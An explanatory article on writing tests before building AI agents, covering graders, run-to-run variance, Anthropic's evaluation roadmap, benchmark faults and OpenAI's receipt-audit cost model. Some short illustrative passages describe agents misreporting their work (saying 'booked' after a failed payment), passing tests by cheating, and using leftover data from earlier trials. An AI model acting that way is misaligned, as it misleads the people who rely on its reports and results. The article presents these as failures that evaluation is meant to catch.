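# Evaluations-first development of AI agents: writing the tests before the model, the sandbox and the release

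## What it means to write an agent's tests first

In evaluations-first development, a team building an AI agent turns the work it wants done into runnable tests before making some or all of its other major decisions: which model to use, how to instruct it, which live systems to connect it to, and when to release it. Engineers usually call this eval-driven development. OpenAI lists it first among its tips to developers in *Evaluation best practices*, and Anthropic, in *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, advises teams to build tests for abilities their agents do not yet have. The idea comes from test-driven development, which some programmers have practised since the 1990s, but it does not fully carry over to agents because they are unusual programs.

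### The parts of a test

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps by calling tools, together with the software that runs it. A tool is any function the model can call, such as one that queries a database, charges a card or sends an email. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes simple chatbots from its definition because the model in them answers questions but does not control the course of the work.

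The agent harness is the software around the model that passes it inputs, runs its tool calls and returns the results. A test score measures the model and harness together. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that the coding model Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of 500 software problems with one harness and 34.9% of the same problems with another.

Anthropic explains the rest of the vocabulary with a flight-booking agent, and the version here adds some invented details. Suppose an airline writes a test case, or task, that asks the agent to book Ms Lind on the cheapest direct flight from Oslo to Lisbon on 3 March. The task has defined inputs (the request, a stored card, a database of flights in a known state) and a criterion for success (exactly one reservation, in the right name, on the right flight). Each attempt by the agent is a trial. In one trial,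 the agent finds the flight, calls the payment tool, gets a timeout, and ends the conversation with the word "booked". The transcript is the full record of the trial, including the search, the failed payment and the last message. The outcome is the state of the environment when the trial ends, which in this case is a reservations table with no row for Ms Lind.

Whether the trial passes depends on the grader, meaning the code, model or person that scores it. The agent will pass if the grader reads only the final message, but fail if the grader queries the database. The testing method in *Agentic AI Reliability* (Vudathala, 2026) checks the system that holds the authoritative record, because a good final answer does not prove that the agent did the work. An evaluation, or eval, is a test that gives an AI system a task and applies grading rules to what the system does.

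### What programmers mean by testing first

In *Canon TDD*, Kent Beck dates his "rediscovery" of test-driven development to between 1994, when he wrote a testing tool called SUnit, and October 1995, when he demonstrated the practice at a conference. In test-driven development, the programmer lists the cases that the new behaviour must handle, then turns exactly one of them into an automated test. The test fails because the code does not exist yet. The programmer changes the code until that test and all the earlier ones pass, tidies the code if necessary, and takes the next case from the list. The old tests stay in place as regression tests, which detect when something that used to work has stopped working.

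Beck considers it a mistake to write all the tests before any of the code. Making the first test pass may change a decision that the other tests depend on, and the programmer then has to redo them. Test-driven development is therefore a slightly awkward reason to give for finishing an agent's test suite before building the agent. *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)* (2026), a proposal for a common format for agent tests, describes a process that begins with evaluation sets made "before writing a single line of agent code", though it also warns against massive theoretical suites.

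Still, there is a fair reason to write agent tests in batches. Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, observes that small changes to a prompt, the written instructions a model works from, cause regressions that nobody notices. Editing a prompt can alter an agent's behaviour on any task, whereas editing one function in an ordinary program mostly affects the code that calls it. The builder therefore learns little from one passing test.

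A more basic difference from ordinary programs is that an agent can give different results for the same input. To measure this variation, Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models with two harnesses and two settings each, ten times over, on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with automated tests. Across these 60,000 trials, an unchanged agent's score varied by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Scores still varied at temperature zero, which in theory removes the randomness from a model's choice of words. Small numerical differences in the software that serves the model are enough to make two runs diverge, often within the first few per cent of the text, and then pursue different solutions. If a team changes a prompt, runs its suite once and sees a gain of two points, the change may not have improved the agent.

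An agent's score can vary far more between runs on a single task than on a whole suite. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on office work in real business software. On this benchmark, one Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense claim in one run and 0.10 in another, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored zero on one of its three attempts at a staff grievance case.

Two measures show this variation. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For an agent that succeeds in 75% of independent trials, pass@3 is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%, while pass^3 is 0.75³, or about 42%. An airline can't book a customer's flight three times and keep the best result, so it should care about the 42%. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved 52.9% of its problems at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% all five times. Their strongest agent was more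 consistent, at 76.2% and 49.1%. The three models they tested are open-weight and behind today's best, so the exact figures probably do not carry over.

The other difference is that several results can be right. A support agent might give ten different answers to one question, all arguably correct (Red Hat, 2026). Google's *Evaluation-driven development* concludes that a developer cannot hard-code the expected output, because both good and bad outputs take forms that nobody anticipated. Anthropic gives an example from τ2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. On a flight-booking task, the model Opus 4.5 used a loophole in the airline's policy to get the customer a better result than the test's designers had thought possible. The grader marked the trial as a failure. Anthropic considers the solution better for the user, which seems right, but an airline might not want an agent to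 use loopholes in its policy, so somebody has to decide whose definition of success the grader applies.

### Four meanings of "first"

Engineers who recommend testing first have different deadlines in mind, and for some the deadline is the choice of model. Anthropic's *Choosing the right model* tells customers considering a switch to build tests of their own use case, and calls a good evaluation set "the most important step in the process". For a team starting from nothing, though, Anthropic offers two routes that both begin with a model. The team can implement with a cheap model and upgrade if it falls short, or implement with a strong one and economise later. OpenAI's guide to building agents similarly recommends setting up evals, taking a baseline with the most capable model, and then trying smaller ones. Tests need a model to run on, so in practice the test set comes before the final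 choice of model, and the first model is provisional.

Others use "tests first" to mean writing the tests before working on the prompt. By May 2024, Anthropic's *Prompt engineering* recommended a test-driven approach, with most of the effort going into the evaluations rather than the wording. Anthropic's current *Prompt engineering overview* assumes readers already have success criteria, a way to test against them, and a first draft of the prompt, so even in this sense a draft may come before the tests.

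Rehan takes this meaning furthest. An engineer writes a specification of the agent's tools, policies and decisions. One coding agent converts the specification into tests, and a second keeps rewriting the prompt until the tests pass. The second agent can learn to pass the tests without producing the behaviour the engineer wanted, so Rehan withholds between 30% and 60% of the tests from it and uses those only for measurement. Of 12 runs on four specifications, 11 produced a prompt that passed every visible test, and those prompts passed 97% of the hidden tests on average. After Rehan changed the requirements, only 7 of 12 runs produced a prompt that passed every visible test, and those prompts passed 78% of the hidden ones.

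A third deadline is the moment the agent gets access to live tools. Malandrino (2026), in *Production Checklist for Tool-Using AI Agents in Enterprise Apps*, wants a team to write down the agent's approved uses, its excluded uses and measurable criteria for success and failure before any technical work begins. In his view, a team that cannot do this precisely is not ready to decide which tools the agent should have. The criteria still have to be turned into tests, and testing is ninth in his list of ten steps. A booking agent tested while connected to the real booking system would buy real tickets, so testing needs to start before the agent has live access.

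Finally, some people take "first" to mean only before release. Diamond Bishop, who directs AI engineering at the monitoring company Datadog, gave a talk on building agents in 2026. The Agentic AI Foundation's summary, *Datadog's 5 Tips for Building AI Agents*, includes the rule "If you don't have an eval system before you launch, don't launch." This is the easiest deadline to meet. OpenAI recommends narrow tests at every stage of development and lists delaying tests until the product ships as a known bad habit.

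A team can keep one of these rules and break another. Suppose the airline compares three models on a careful set of forty booking tasks before picking one, but connects all three to the live reservation system to get realistic results. It has tested before choosing a model but not before granting access to live tools. A rival airline takes whichever model its cloud supplier offers, spends two months adjusting prompts by feel, and writes its first tests a week before launch, but keeps the agent on a copy of the database throughout. The rival has broken the rules on models and prompts but kept the rules on live tools and release, and it has probably taken the smaller risk.

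In *Plato's Cave of AI Agent Evals*, Haldar proposes a thought experiment in which a client and a builder never meet or speak, yet everyone is satisfied. The client supplies only a set of test cases, and the builder supplies only an agent that reaches the agreed score. If the client wants different behaviour, it changes the tests. Haldar concedes that a fixed set of examples cannot always capture the nuance of a business problem.

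### Five precautions, with the tests in front

Testing is one precaution among several. With the tests at the front, the five that recur in advice on agents are:

1. Evaluation addresses the agent that reports a booking it never made.
2. A sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which systems an agent's actions can affect, addresses the mistake that would otherwise spread; Husain (2026), in *Don't Build Agents, Build Environments*, describes its purpose as keeping the damage small when something breaks.
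3. Identity controls, which give each agent its own credentials and only the permissions its task needs, address the agent that borrows a user's login, can do whatever the user can do, and leaves nobody able to tell afterwards which of them acted.
4. Logging addresses the agent whose own account of events is wrong, provided that a system outside the agent keeps the record.
5. Human override, the means by which a person approves, interrupts, halts or reverses an agent's actions, addresses the error that runs on from one automated step to the next, which is the danger that eSecurity Planet stresses in *AI Agent Safety Checklist*.

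No item on the list replaces another. ISACA's *Four Governance Questions to Ask Before an AI Agent Goes Live* warns that an agent can use a valid credential in a way that conflicts with the purpose of the access. A booking agent with narrow permission to issue refunds can still refund the wrong passenger.

The sequence combines advice from several sources, which disagree on the order. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) puts evaluation before technical limits on what the agent may do. Google Cloud recommends testing single components, then analyzing the whole path an agent takes to its result, then releasing the agent gradually, from a sandbox to a small group of users and then to everyone. eSecurity Planet lists human approval before evaluation. Malandrino covers identity second, logs fifth and testing ninth.

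Taken literally, the order is also hard to follow. To run even the one test about Ms Lind, the team needs a reservations database it can inspect and reset, which is effectively a sandbox, and a transcript, which is a log. Some practitioners would also build a working agent before writing the tests. *Improve Agentic Performance with Evals and Error Analysis, Part 1*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, argues that agents can fail in so many ways that it is usually better to build a quick prototype, read a handful of its outputs, and only then decide what to measure. What must exist before anyone can run the first test? Once those pieces are in place, does the order in which a team adds the rest affect how well the agent works?

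## Anthropic's method: from manual checks to a test suite

A team can write its first test by Anthropic's method with little more than an agent that somebody is already trying out by hand. Anthropic's roadmap, published in January 2026, has nine steps, from the first few tasks to deciding who maintains the test suite. The advice is based on experience with the company's own products and those of its customers, not on an experiment.

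### Where the first tasks come from

Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures. Teams often put off writing tests because they think they need hundreds, but early in an agent's development, a single change to a prompt or tool often has a large effect, which a small sample is enough to show. If an agent passes 70% of a suite of 40 independent tasks, the standard error of that score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 40), or about 7 percentage points, so a rise from 40% to 70% stands out clearly. Once most of the remaining gains are small, the team needs a larger and harder suite.

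The easiest source of tasks is the checking that developers already do by hand before each release. If the agent has users, the bug tracker and support queue are further sources, and Anthropic suggests starting with the failures that affect users most. Marius Buleandra, who helps Anthropic's customers with their evals, suggests copying the format of a public benchmark and replacing its contents as a shortcut for the first task.

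Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, which builds on a talk by Buleandra, points out, however, that complaints cover only the failures visible enough for someone to report. It recommends having a cheap model search unread transcripts for unusual sequences of tool calls and suspicious successes. Arize sells software for this kind of work, but its point about complaints holds, since a customer who gets a refund he was not owed will probably not report it.

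### One task in full

Anthropic illustrates its graders with a support agent that handles a refund for a frustrated customer. Anthropic lists the checks but doesn't specify the customer, the database or the full policy, so those details are invented here.

A second model plays Mr Okafor, a customer who writes to a shop that his kettle arrived cracked and he wants his money back. The model is instructed to stay annoyed and to give his order number and postcode only if the agent asks for them.

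At the start of every trial, the shop's database holds two orders in Mr Okafor's name. The kettle cost $58 plus $6 for delivery and arrived nine days ago. The toaster cost $80 and arrived seventy days ago. It is included so that the agent could pick the wrong order. The refunds table is empty, and Mr Okafor's support ticket is open. The test also fixes today's date, because otherwise the kettle's refund period would eventually expire and the task would break.

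The agent can look up the shop's policy, which is to refund damaged goods within 30 days of delivery, including the delivery charge, to the card the customer paid with. The agent must confirm the order number and postcode before it changes an order. It can refund up to $100 by itself but must pass larger refunds to a person. After sending a confirmation, it closes the ticket.

The reference solution, which comes next, is a known way of doing the task that passes every grader. In this case, it consists of a few polite messages written by a person and a short script that confirms the customer's identity, reads the order, refunds $64 to the card, sends the confirmation and closes the ticket. An engineer runs it before any agent attempts the task. If it fails, the problem is in the task or the graders.

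The graders check three kinds of evidence. A state check queries the database when the trial ends to confirm that there is exactly one refund, of $64 on the kettle order, that the ticket is closed, and that nothing else has changed. A second piece of code reads the transcript to confirm that an identity check succeeded before the refund, that the agent never tried to refund more than $100, and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. Finally, a model compares the conversation with a rubric, a written list of criteria, which requires the agent to show some empathy, explain the resolution clearly, and describe the policy accurately.

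The exact figure of $64 matters. The code in Anthropic's illustration checks only that a refund went through and was no more than $100, so an agent that refunded $5, or refunded the toaster, could pass. The limit is still worth checking separately, because the final state of the database would not show that an agent first tried to refund $640, got an error and then corrected itself.

### How a correct run can fail

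Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts working separately would agree on whether an attempt passed. It is easy to write a version of the kettle task that doesn't meet this standard.

Suppose the policy does not mention delivery charges, and the grader accepts only a refund of $58. An agent that refunds the full $64 fails, although plenty of shop managers would have done the same. An agent that writes "$64" in its last message fails if the grader searches for "$64.00". An agent that leaves the ticket open in case Mr Okafor replies fails if the grader requires it to be closed, even if the instructions never mention tickets. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, found the same kind of flaw as in the ticket example. Where a task called for a script but did not specify where to save it, and the tests checked only one location, an agent could fail through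 no fault of its own.

A reference solution catches only some of these errors, because the engineer who writes it knows what the graders expect. The script will refund $58, close the ticket and pass every check. The second safeguard is to look at how agents perform. In Anthropic's experience, when a leading model fails a task in every one of many trials, the task is usually broken.

The suite also needs cases in which the agent should refuse. If every customer in it deserves a refund, an agent that refunds everybody gets full marks. The suite therefore needs other tasks alongside the kettle one, such as one in which Mr Okafor asks for a refund on the toaster, one in which the caller gives the wrong postcode, and one in which the agent has to refer a claim for a broken $140 blender to a person.

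Anthropic learned to test both when a model should search and when it shouldn't while building web search into its Claude chatbot. The team wanted Claude to search for things like today's weather and to answer from memory when someone asked who founded Apple. A suite that tested only the first kind of question would have favoured a model that searched for almost everything. The team wrote tests for both, but still needed many rounds of changes to the prompts and the tests to balance the two behaviours. Anthropic gives no figures for the improvement.

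### Code, models and people as graders

Each kind of grader suits a different part of the kettle task.

| Grader | Its job in the kettle task | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Queries the refunds table and looks for the identity check in the transcript | Fast, cheap, and gives the same verdict every time | Rejects correct answers in a form its author did not expect; cannot judge tone |
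| Model | Reads the conversation against the rubric | Copes with free text and with several right answers | Verdicts vary between runs; costs more than code; needs checking against human verdicts |
| Person | A support manager scores a sample of conversations with the same rubric | The closest thing to an expert user's judgement | Slow and expensive; reviewers get tired and disagree |

Anthropic recommends grading with code wherever that works, with a model where the task needs more flexibility, and with people mainly to check the model's grading. Instructions for a model grader should let it answer "Unknown" when it lacks the information, so that it does not invent a verdict. Anthropic also recommends a separate call for each criterion instead of one call that scores everything. Arize adds that a team should record the grading model and prompt, because switching to a newer grading model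 can change the scores even if the agent stays the same.

The team then has to combine the results. It can require every grader to pass, add up weighted scores and set a threshold, or mix the two. A mixture seems right for refunds. The state, identity and limit checks should all be compulsory, because a polite tone doesn't make up for sending money to a stranger, but tone can count towards a score. Anthropic also favours partial credit, since an agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but fails to process the refund is better than one that fails immediately. Partial credit helps a developer compare two versions of an agent, but it is less useful for deciding whether to release one, because Mr Okafor doesn't get his refund in either case.

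### Outcome or path

It is often better to grade the outcome than to check, as many people instinctively do, that the agent made particular tool calls in a particular order. Anthropic found such checks too brittle, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's author did not think of. If the kettle test required the agent to read the policy before confirming the customer's identity, an agent that did those two things in the opposite order would fail, even if the result in the database were identical.

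The exception is a rule about how the agent must do the work, because breaking such a rule may not change the outcome. The refunds table looks the same whether or not the agent confirmed who Mr Okafor was. If the agent skipped that step but happened to be talking to the right person, the outcome is perfect, but the shop should still count the run as a failure. It should also count the attempted $640 refund as a failure. Anthropic's own example includes such checks, requiring calls to verify identity, process a refund of no more than $100 and send a confirmation.

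One way to decide is to ask whether a step would still matter if everything turned out well. The identity check would still matter, but reading the policy first would not if the agent got the policy right. Arize recommends examining both outcome and path in general, partly because an agent can reach the right result by issuing risky commands or by retrying until something works. It also points out that an agent may do everything properly and fail because an outside service timed out, which a grader that checks only the outcome would count as the agent's error.

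### Giving every trial the same start

Each trial should begin from a clean copy of the environment. If the refund from the first trial is still in the database during the second, a careful agent will tell Mr Okafor that he has already received his refund, and it will fail the trial. Leftover data can also give an agent an unfair advantage. In some of Anthropic's internal tests, Claude gained one by reading the history of code changes from previous trials.

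For agents that work on large systems, building a resettable environment can take most of the effort. Buleandra described a start-up whose agent diagnoses and repairs faults in computer infrastructure. There was no shortcut, so the team had to simulate a whole cluster of machines, fill it with realistic data, recreate past incidents, and build in a way to rewind the simulation to a chosen moment.

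The size of the test machine also affects the score. For Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran the same Claude model and harness on the same Terminal-Bench tasks under six memory and processing configurations. The score was 6 percentage points higher with no cap than under the strictest limits. Up to about three times the benchmark's recommended resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes and did not significantly change the score. Beyond that, agents began to solve problems they could not solve before, for instance by installing software packages too large for the tighter memory limits. Tight limits may therefore favor an agent that writes lean code over one that relies on heavy tools, and loose limits may do the reverse.

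The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory made a difference of 1.54 points. Anthropic concludes that a lead of less than 3 points on a public leaderboard deserves scepticism unless both agents ran on documented, matching set-ups. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench have since used Anthropic's method to set time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0, which produces fewer timeouts and errors than the previous version. Product teams have a simpler problem than leaderboard maintainers, because they can give the test machine roughly the resources the agent will have in production.

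### When the test is wrong

The best-documented case of faulty testing involves CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which an agent receives the code and data from a scientific paper, gets the code to run, and answers questions about the results. The model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% and later 95%. Anthropic lists faults in the tests, including a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991…, and adds that the higher score also came with a less restrictive harness.

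In December 2025, the benchmark's maintainers separated the two causes in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* and found that the harness mattered more. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had replaced their standard harness with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which raised the score from 42% to 78%. Correcting the grading then added the remaining 17 points.

The grading faults were subtle. The maintainers had run every task three times and accepted any answer within a statistical range around their own results. When all three runs produced exactly the same number, the range left no room for tiny differences in computer arithmetic, so correct answers failed. Other tasks could reasonably be read in more than one way. The maintainers checked Opus 4.5's answers by hand and marked eight more tasks as correct. They dropped a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online.

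They had checked the benchmark carefully when they built it, but the best agents at the time scored about 20%, and few of these faults showed up until an agent was good enough to run into them. A team that writes tests for work its agent cannot yet do should expect the same problem.

The effect of the harness makes it harder to choose a model. Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score, but the slightly older Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher with the maintainers' harness than with Claude Code. With the maintainers' harness, Opus 4.1 beat Opus 4.5 by 51% to 42%. A team that kept that harness and swapped in the new model would have wrongly concluded that the new model was worse.

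Anthropic's other example comes from METR, a research organisation that estimates the length of tasks AI agents can complete, based on how long a human expert would need. In several of its tasks, the instructions were to improve a result until it reached a stated score, but agents passed only if they exceeded that score. Models that followed the instructions, including Claude, therefore scored lower than models that ignored the stated goal.

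METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) indicates how common faults are, even in a suite written by specialists. When METR revised its 170 tasks, it removed 15 and changed the definitions of 40 more, about a third of the suite in total. The usual reasons were confusing descriptions, scoring errors, and tasks that an agent could pass by cheating.

### Reading the transcripts

The main defence against all these errors is to read transcripts of what the agent did, which show whether it made a real mistake or the grader rejected a good answer. Anthropic does not trust a score until someone has looked into the details of the test and read some transcripts.

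Reading transcripts can also show that a high score is misleading. Buleandra was testing a new model on data analysis, and it beat its predecessor by nine points. Before reporting this to Anthropic's researchers, he read the transcripts. The new model tended to add a LIMIT clause to its database queries, which caps the number of rows returned. This is sensible, but here it also happened to avoid a bug in the harness. When Buleandra fixed the bug, much of the gain disappeared.

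Reading the runs takes time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that each task is run six times, and that the roughly 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day. In practice, an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks, tasks need repair, and several people review the runs that software or a colleague has flagged as possible cheating. A company with 40 refund tasks has far less to read and could probably get through every failure in an afternoon.

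### Keeping the suite useful

Anthropic divides tests into two suites. A capability suite measures what the agent can do, and it should start with a low pass rate so that there is room to improve. A regression suite should have a pass rate close to 100%. As the agent improves, tasks move from the first suite to the second. The kettle task might start as a test of whether the agent can handle a refund, and a year later run after every change to check that refunds still work.

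A capability suite stops being informative once the agent passes nearly every solvable task, which engineers call saturation. SWE-bench Verified is close to that point. Anthropic's Alex Albert reported in May 2026 that Claude's score had risen from 62% to 87% in about a year, according to InfoQ (2026). The next model can add at most 13 points, however much better it is. METR has a similar problem, and since May 2026 it has warned that its estimates are unreliable for tasks that would take a person more than 16 hours.

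Saturation can mislead a product team too. Qodo, a start-up that makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Opus 4.5 because its tests gave the model one attempt at short problems, while the improvement was in longer and more complicated work. Qodo then wrote new tests for that work, which made the improvement much easier to see.

Anthropic tried several ways of dividing this upkeep and settled on a central team that owns the testing software, while product teams and subject experts write most of the tasks. It encourages companies to let salespeople and customer-support managers contribute tasks too, using Claude Code for the programming. This makes sense for refunds, because the support manager knows better than the engineer which refunds are fair.

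### What Anthropic and its customers did

Anthropic built Claude Code before writing evals for it. Boris Cherny, who created it, recalled in a 2025 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Claude Code*, that "there was no master plan". He was trying out odd uses for the model and gave one experiment access to his computer's terminal. He was soon using it every day, and so were his colleagues after he shared it. The team first improved the product using feedback from employees and customers. It added evals later, starting with narrow behaviors such as concise answers and file edits, then moving to vaguer ones such as over-engineering.

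Bolt, which makes an agent that builds apps, also had a widely used product before it had evals. It then spent three months on a testing system that analyses the agent's code, uses other agents to test the apps in a browser, and has a model judge whether the agent followed its instructions.

Descript's agent edits video, where success is partly a matter of taste. The company sorted its criteria into three groups: don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well. People graded the results at first. Later, a model graded them using criteria from the product team, with occasional human checks. By the time of the talk listed as Anthropic's *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (2026), Descript was replaying real customers' projects and could measure quality, cost and speed within six hours of changing models.

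Even the workshop in Anthropic's *Eval-driven agent development* (2026) starts with an existing agent, one that works unreliably. Participants write ten test cases, watch the agent fail, edit the prompt, and run the cases again. At the end, they set up the tests to block any later change that makes the agent worse.

Claude Code had a much larger suite by the spring of 2026, but users still noticed some problems before the tests detected them. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes, and the tests failed to prevent each one for a different reason.

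On 4 March, the team reduced the default amount of reasoning the model did before answering. Internal tests had shown slightly lower intelligence and much shorter waits, which the team judged a good tradeoff. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April. The tests could not show how much users would mind the drop in intelligence.

On 26 March, an attempt to save money introduced a bug. Once a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past code review, several kinds of automated test, and employees' own use of the product, and it appeared only in old sessions. A suite in which every trial starts fresh, as the roadmap recommends, would miss a fault like this unless one of its tasks simulated a long idle period.

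On 16 April, the team added a line to the system prompt, the instructions the model receives in every session. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and usually to 100 words in its final answer. Weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. After the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. The team withdrew the line on 20 April. A 3% drop is one or two tasks in a suite of 50, so the kind of small suite that works well for a new agent would probably have missed it.

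Anthropic now runs a broad suite of tests on each model separately for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised slower, more gradual releases for any change that might reduce the model's intelligence, which suggests that it does not expect the suite to catch every problem.

In July, Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code, told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that the team is not completely confident that a prompt change is an improvement. The team began by testing whether Claude fixes bugs correctly and is now adding tests for habits that annoy people, such as stopping after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue. These tests come from user complaints, ranked by priority. Her colleague Thariq Shihipar recalled that when he added the tool that lets Claude ask the user a question, the team had fewer evals and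 relied mostly on employees trying it out.

### Why Anthropic still recommends writing tests early

Anthropic tells teams to write tests for abilities their agents do not yet have, which is a little surprising given this history. Claude Code succeeded without such tests, and some practitioners think a team cannot know what to test until it has watched an agent fail.

One of Anthropic's reasons for writing tests early is that it forces engineers to agree on how the agent should handle unusual cases. Two engineers can read the same specification and come away with different ideas about whether a refund for a cracked kettle includes the delivery charge, and it is easier to settle this before the agent has handled a thousand refunds. If the team waits, it has to work out what success means from the behaviour of a live system, which may include mistakes that everyone has got used to.

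The other reason is that models keep improving. Anthropic often builds features that work only passably today, betting that a model a few months away will do them well. In the 2025 interview, Wu said the team planned its roadmap around what models would be good at in three months. The team can check these bets with a suite of tasks that the agent mostly fails. When a new model comes out, the team runs the suite to see which features have started to work.

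The same suite makes changing models faster. Anthropic estimates that a team with evals can upgrade in days while its competitors spend weeks testing. By July 2026, Wu was calling this the main reason for building up Claude Code's tests. When a new model arrives, the team runs all of them. If Fable, for example, does better than Opus 4.8 on every test, the team can replace the old model directly. That same month, Anthropic advertised *Evals for AI Agents* (2026), an online seminar for product builders, as a way to decide quickly whether a new model is worth adopting.

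Anthropic sells the new models, so it gains when customers can switch to them quickly. Its figures of days and weeks are estimates, not based on a measured comparison. But Descript's six hours is a real example of how fast a switch can be, and the same tests would make it just as easy to move to a competitor's model.

These reasons apply to different tasks. Tests based on failures protect what the agent already does, and a team can write them only after something has failed. Tests of planned abilities come from the product's requirements, so the team can write them on the first day. A shop that plans to let its refund agent handle exchanges next year could write ten exchange tasks now, expect the agent to fail nearly all of them, and ignore those results when deciding whether to release it. Most of the effort goes into writing the tests. When an audience member asked in July whether Anthropic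 would build better tools for making evals, Wu replied that skill was more of a constraint than tools, because customers take a long time to write good evals.

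## OpenAI's receipt-checking example: tests tied to costs

Evals take customers so long partly because somebody has to work out the right answer to every task. In June 2025, OpenAI published *Eval Driven System Design*, a worked example written with the engineering firm Fractional, in which the AI system drafts those answers and experts correct them. The example also converts test scores into dollars, so that a team can tell which failures are worth fixing. It uses an invented company and photographs of real receipts.

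Employees at this company upload photos of their receipts, and accountants decide which expenses to audit. OpenAI replaces the accountants' initial review with two model calls. The extraction call turns the photo into a record of the merchant, the place, the items, the prices and any handwritten notes. The audit call uses only that record to determine whether the receipt needs an audit. A receipt needs one if the expense is unrelated to travel, the total is over $50, the sums don't add up, or somebody has written an X on it.

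The receipt checker isn't strictly an agent, because the software fixes the order of the steps and the models call no tools. OpenAI calls such a chain a workflow. The example makes a good first case because things can go wrong in only two places.

### A rough version before the tests

The project begins with interviews in which the accountants explain how they decide. The team then collects receipts that have no recorded correct answers. Before there are any tests, an engineer builds the quickest system they can that accepts a photo and returns an answer in the right format. The model o4-mini wrote the first extraction prompt from a description of the problem. OpenAI sees little point in polishing a prompt until there is a benchmark to judge it by.

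The rough version is meant to produce drafts. The record of a receipt with four items has 36 fields, plus any handwritten notes, and filling them all in by hand would take accountants away from their own jobs. If the system gets most of the fields right, an accountant only has to correct the rest and check the audit decision. The graders then compare the output of later versions with the corrected records.

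The team also learns by talking to the accountants while they make corrections, which can reveal rules that an initial specification would probably miss. For example, the accountants counted a snow broom from a car-parts shop as a travel expense, because a driver might need one to clear the windscreen.

This shortcut carries a risk that OpenAI doesn't discuss. An accountant checking a plausible draft may overlook a mistake, which the test will then treat as the right answer. A team could estimate how often this happens by asking an expert to fill in a few records from the photo alone and comparing them with the checked drafts.

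OpenAI suggests choosing which receipts to label next by running several models on the unlabelled ones and picking those on which the models disagree. If a weak model and a strong one give the same answer, the receipt is probably easy. This makes good use of the experts' time, but it also fills the test set with hard receipts, so the failure rate on the test will be higher than in real use.

In this example, the tests come after the first model and prompt, but before the serious work on either. OpenAI's guide to its testing tools might lead one to expect them earlier, because it compares evals to behaviour-driven development, where programmers specify how a system should behave before they build it. The receipt team could specify the four audit rules in advance, but it needed the drafts to get the answers.

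### Testing each stage and the whole

One Walmart receipt shows why a team should test the two models separately as well as together. The extraction model misread some of the prices. In its record, the four items add up to $48.42, while the subtotal is $50.77. The audit model added the subtotal to the tax of $4.19 and got the stated total of $54.96, but it never added up the items, so it reported no arithmetic error.

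The receipt still correctly went to audit, because the goods were not for travel and cost more than $50. A test of only the final decision would therefore have passed this run, even though both models made mistakes. Neither of those rules applies to a $30 fuel receipt, so the arithmetic check could have determined whether it went to audit.

The two mistakes may also have hidden each other. If the paper receipt added up, as shop receipts normally do, "no arithmetic error" was true of the paper but false of the record given to the audit model, and a grader that compared the model's answer with the experts' would have marked it correct.

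OpenAI therefore asks how well the extraction model reads the photo, how well the audit model decides from the record it receives, and how often the whole system reaches the right decision from the photo. The audit model's test has to allow for bad input. If the extraction model leaves out an item, the audit model should report that the sums don't match, even though the paper receipt is fine. A team that treats this report as the audit model's mistake and edits the prompt until it goes away could teach the model to ignore its input.

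The finished suite has 18 graders. Twelve check the record, five check the audit decision and the four rules behind it, and one uses a model to judge the reasoning. The published code separates the stages less cleanly than the text recommends. It always runs the audit model on the extraction model's record, and the five decision graders compare the result with the experts' decision. Only the reasoning grader takes the audit model's input into account. To test the audit model on its own, a team would also need to run it on the experts' corrected records.

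### What a mistake costs

The suite's 18 scores don't show which failures matter most, so OpenAI uses a simple model of the company's costs. The company handles 1 million receipts a year, of which 5%, or 50,000, need an audit. An audit costs $2, and failing to audit a receipt that needed it costs $30 on average. Accountants first review each receipt, at a cost of 20 cents per receipt. They miss 3% of the receipts that need an audit and send 2% of the others to audit unnecessarily.

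| Existing process | Receipts a year | Cost of each | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First look | 1,000,000 | $0.20 | $200,000 |
| Necessary audits | 48,500 | $2 | $97,000 |
| Unnecessary audits | 19,000 | $2 | $38,000 |
| Missed audits | 1,500 | $30 | $45,000 |
| Total | | | $380,000 |

The two kinds of audit together cost $135,000, the figure OpenAI gives. Without mistakes, audits would cost $100,000 and there would be no losses.

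Under the same assumptions, if the miss rate rises by one percentage point, the company fails to audit 500 more receipts that need it. Each costs the company $30 but saves a $2 audit, so the net cost is $14,000. If the rate of unnecessary audits rises by one point, the company pays $19,000 for 9,500 more audits. A missed audit is 15 times as expensive as an unnecessary one, but a point of unnecessary audits costs more because 19 times as many receipts don't need an audit as do.

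The new system costs about 1 cent per receipt to run, which saves $190,000 a year before counting its mistakes, so it can be much less accurate than the accountants and still be cheaper. With an 8% rate for both kinds of error, it would cost $374,000, slightly less than the existing process.

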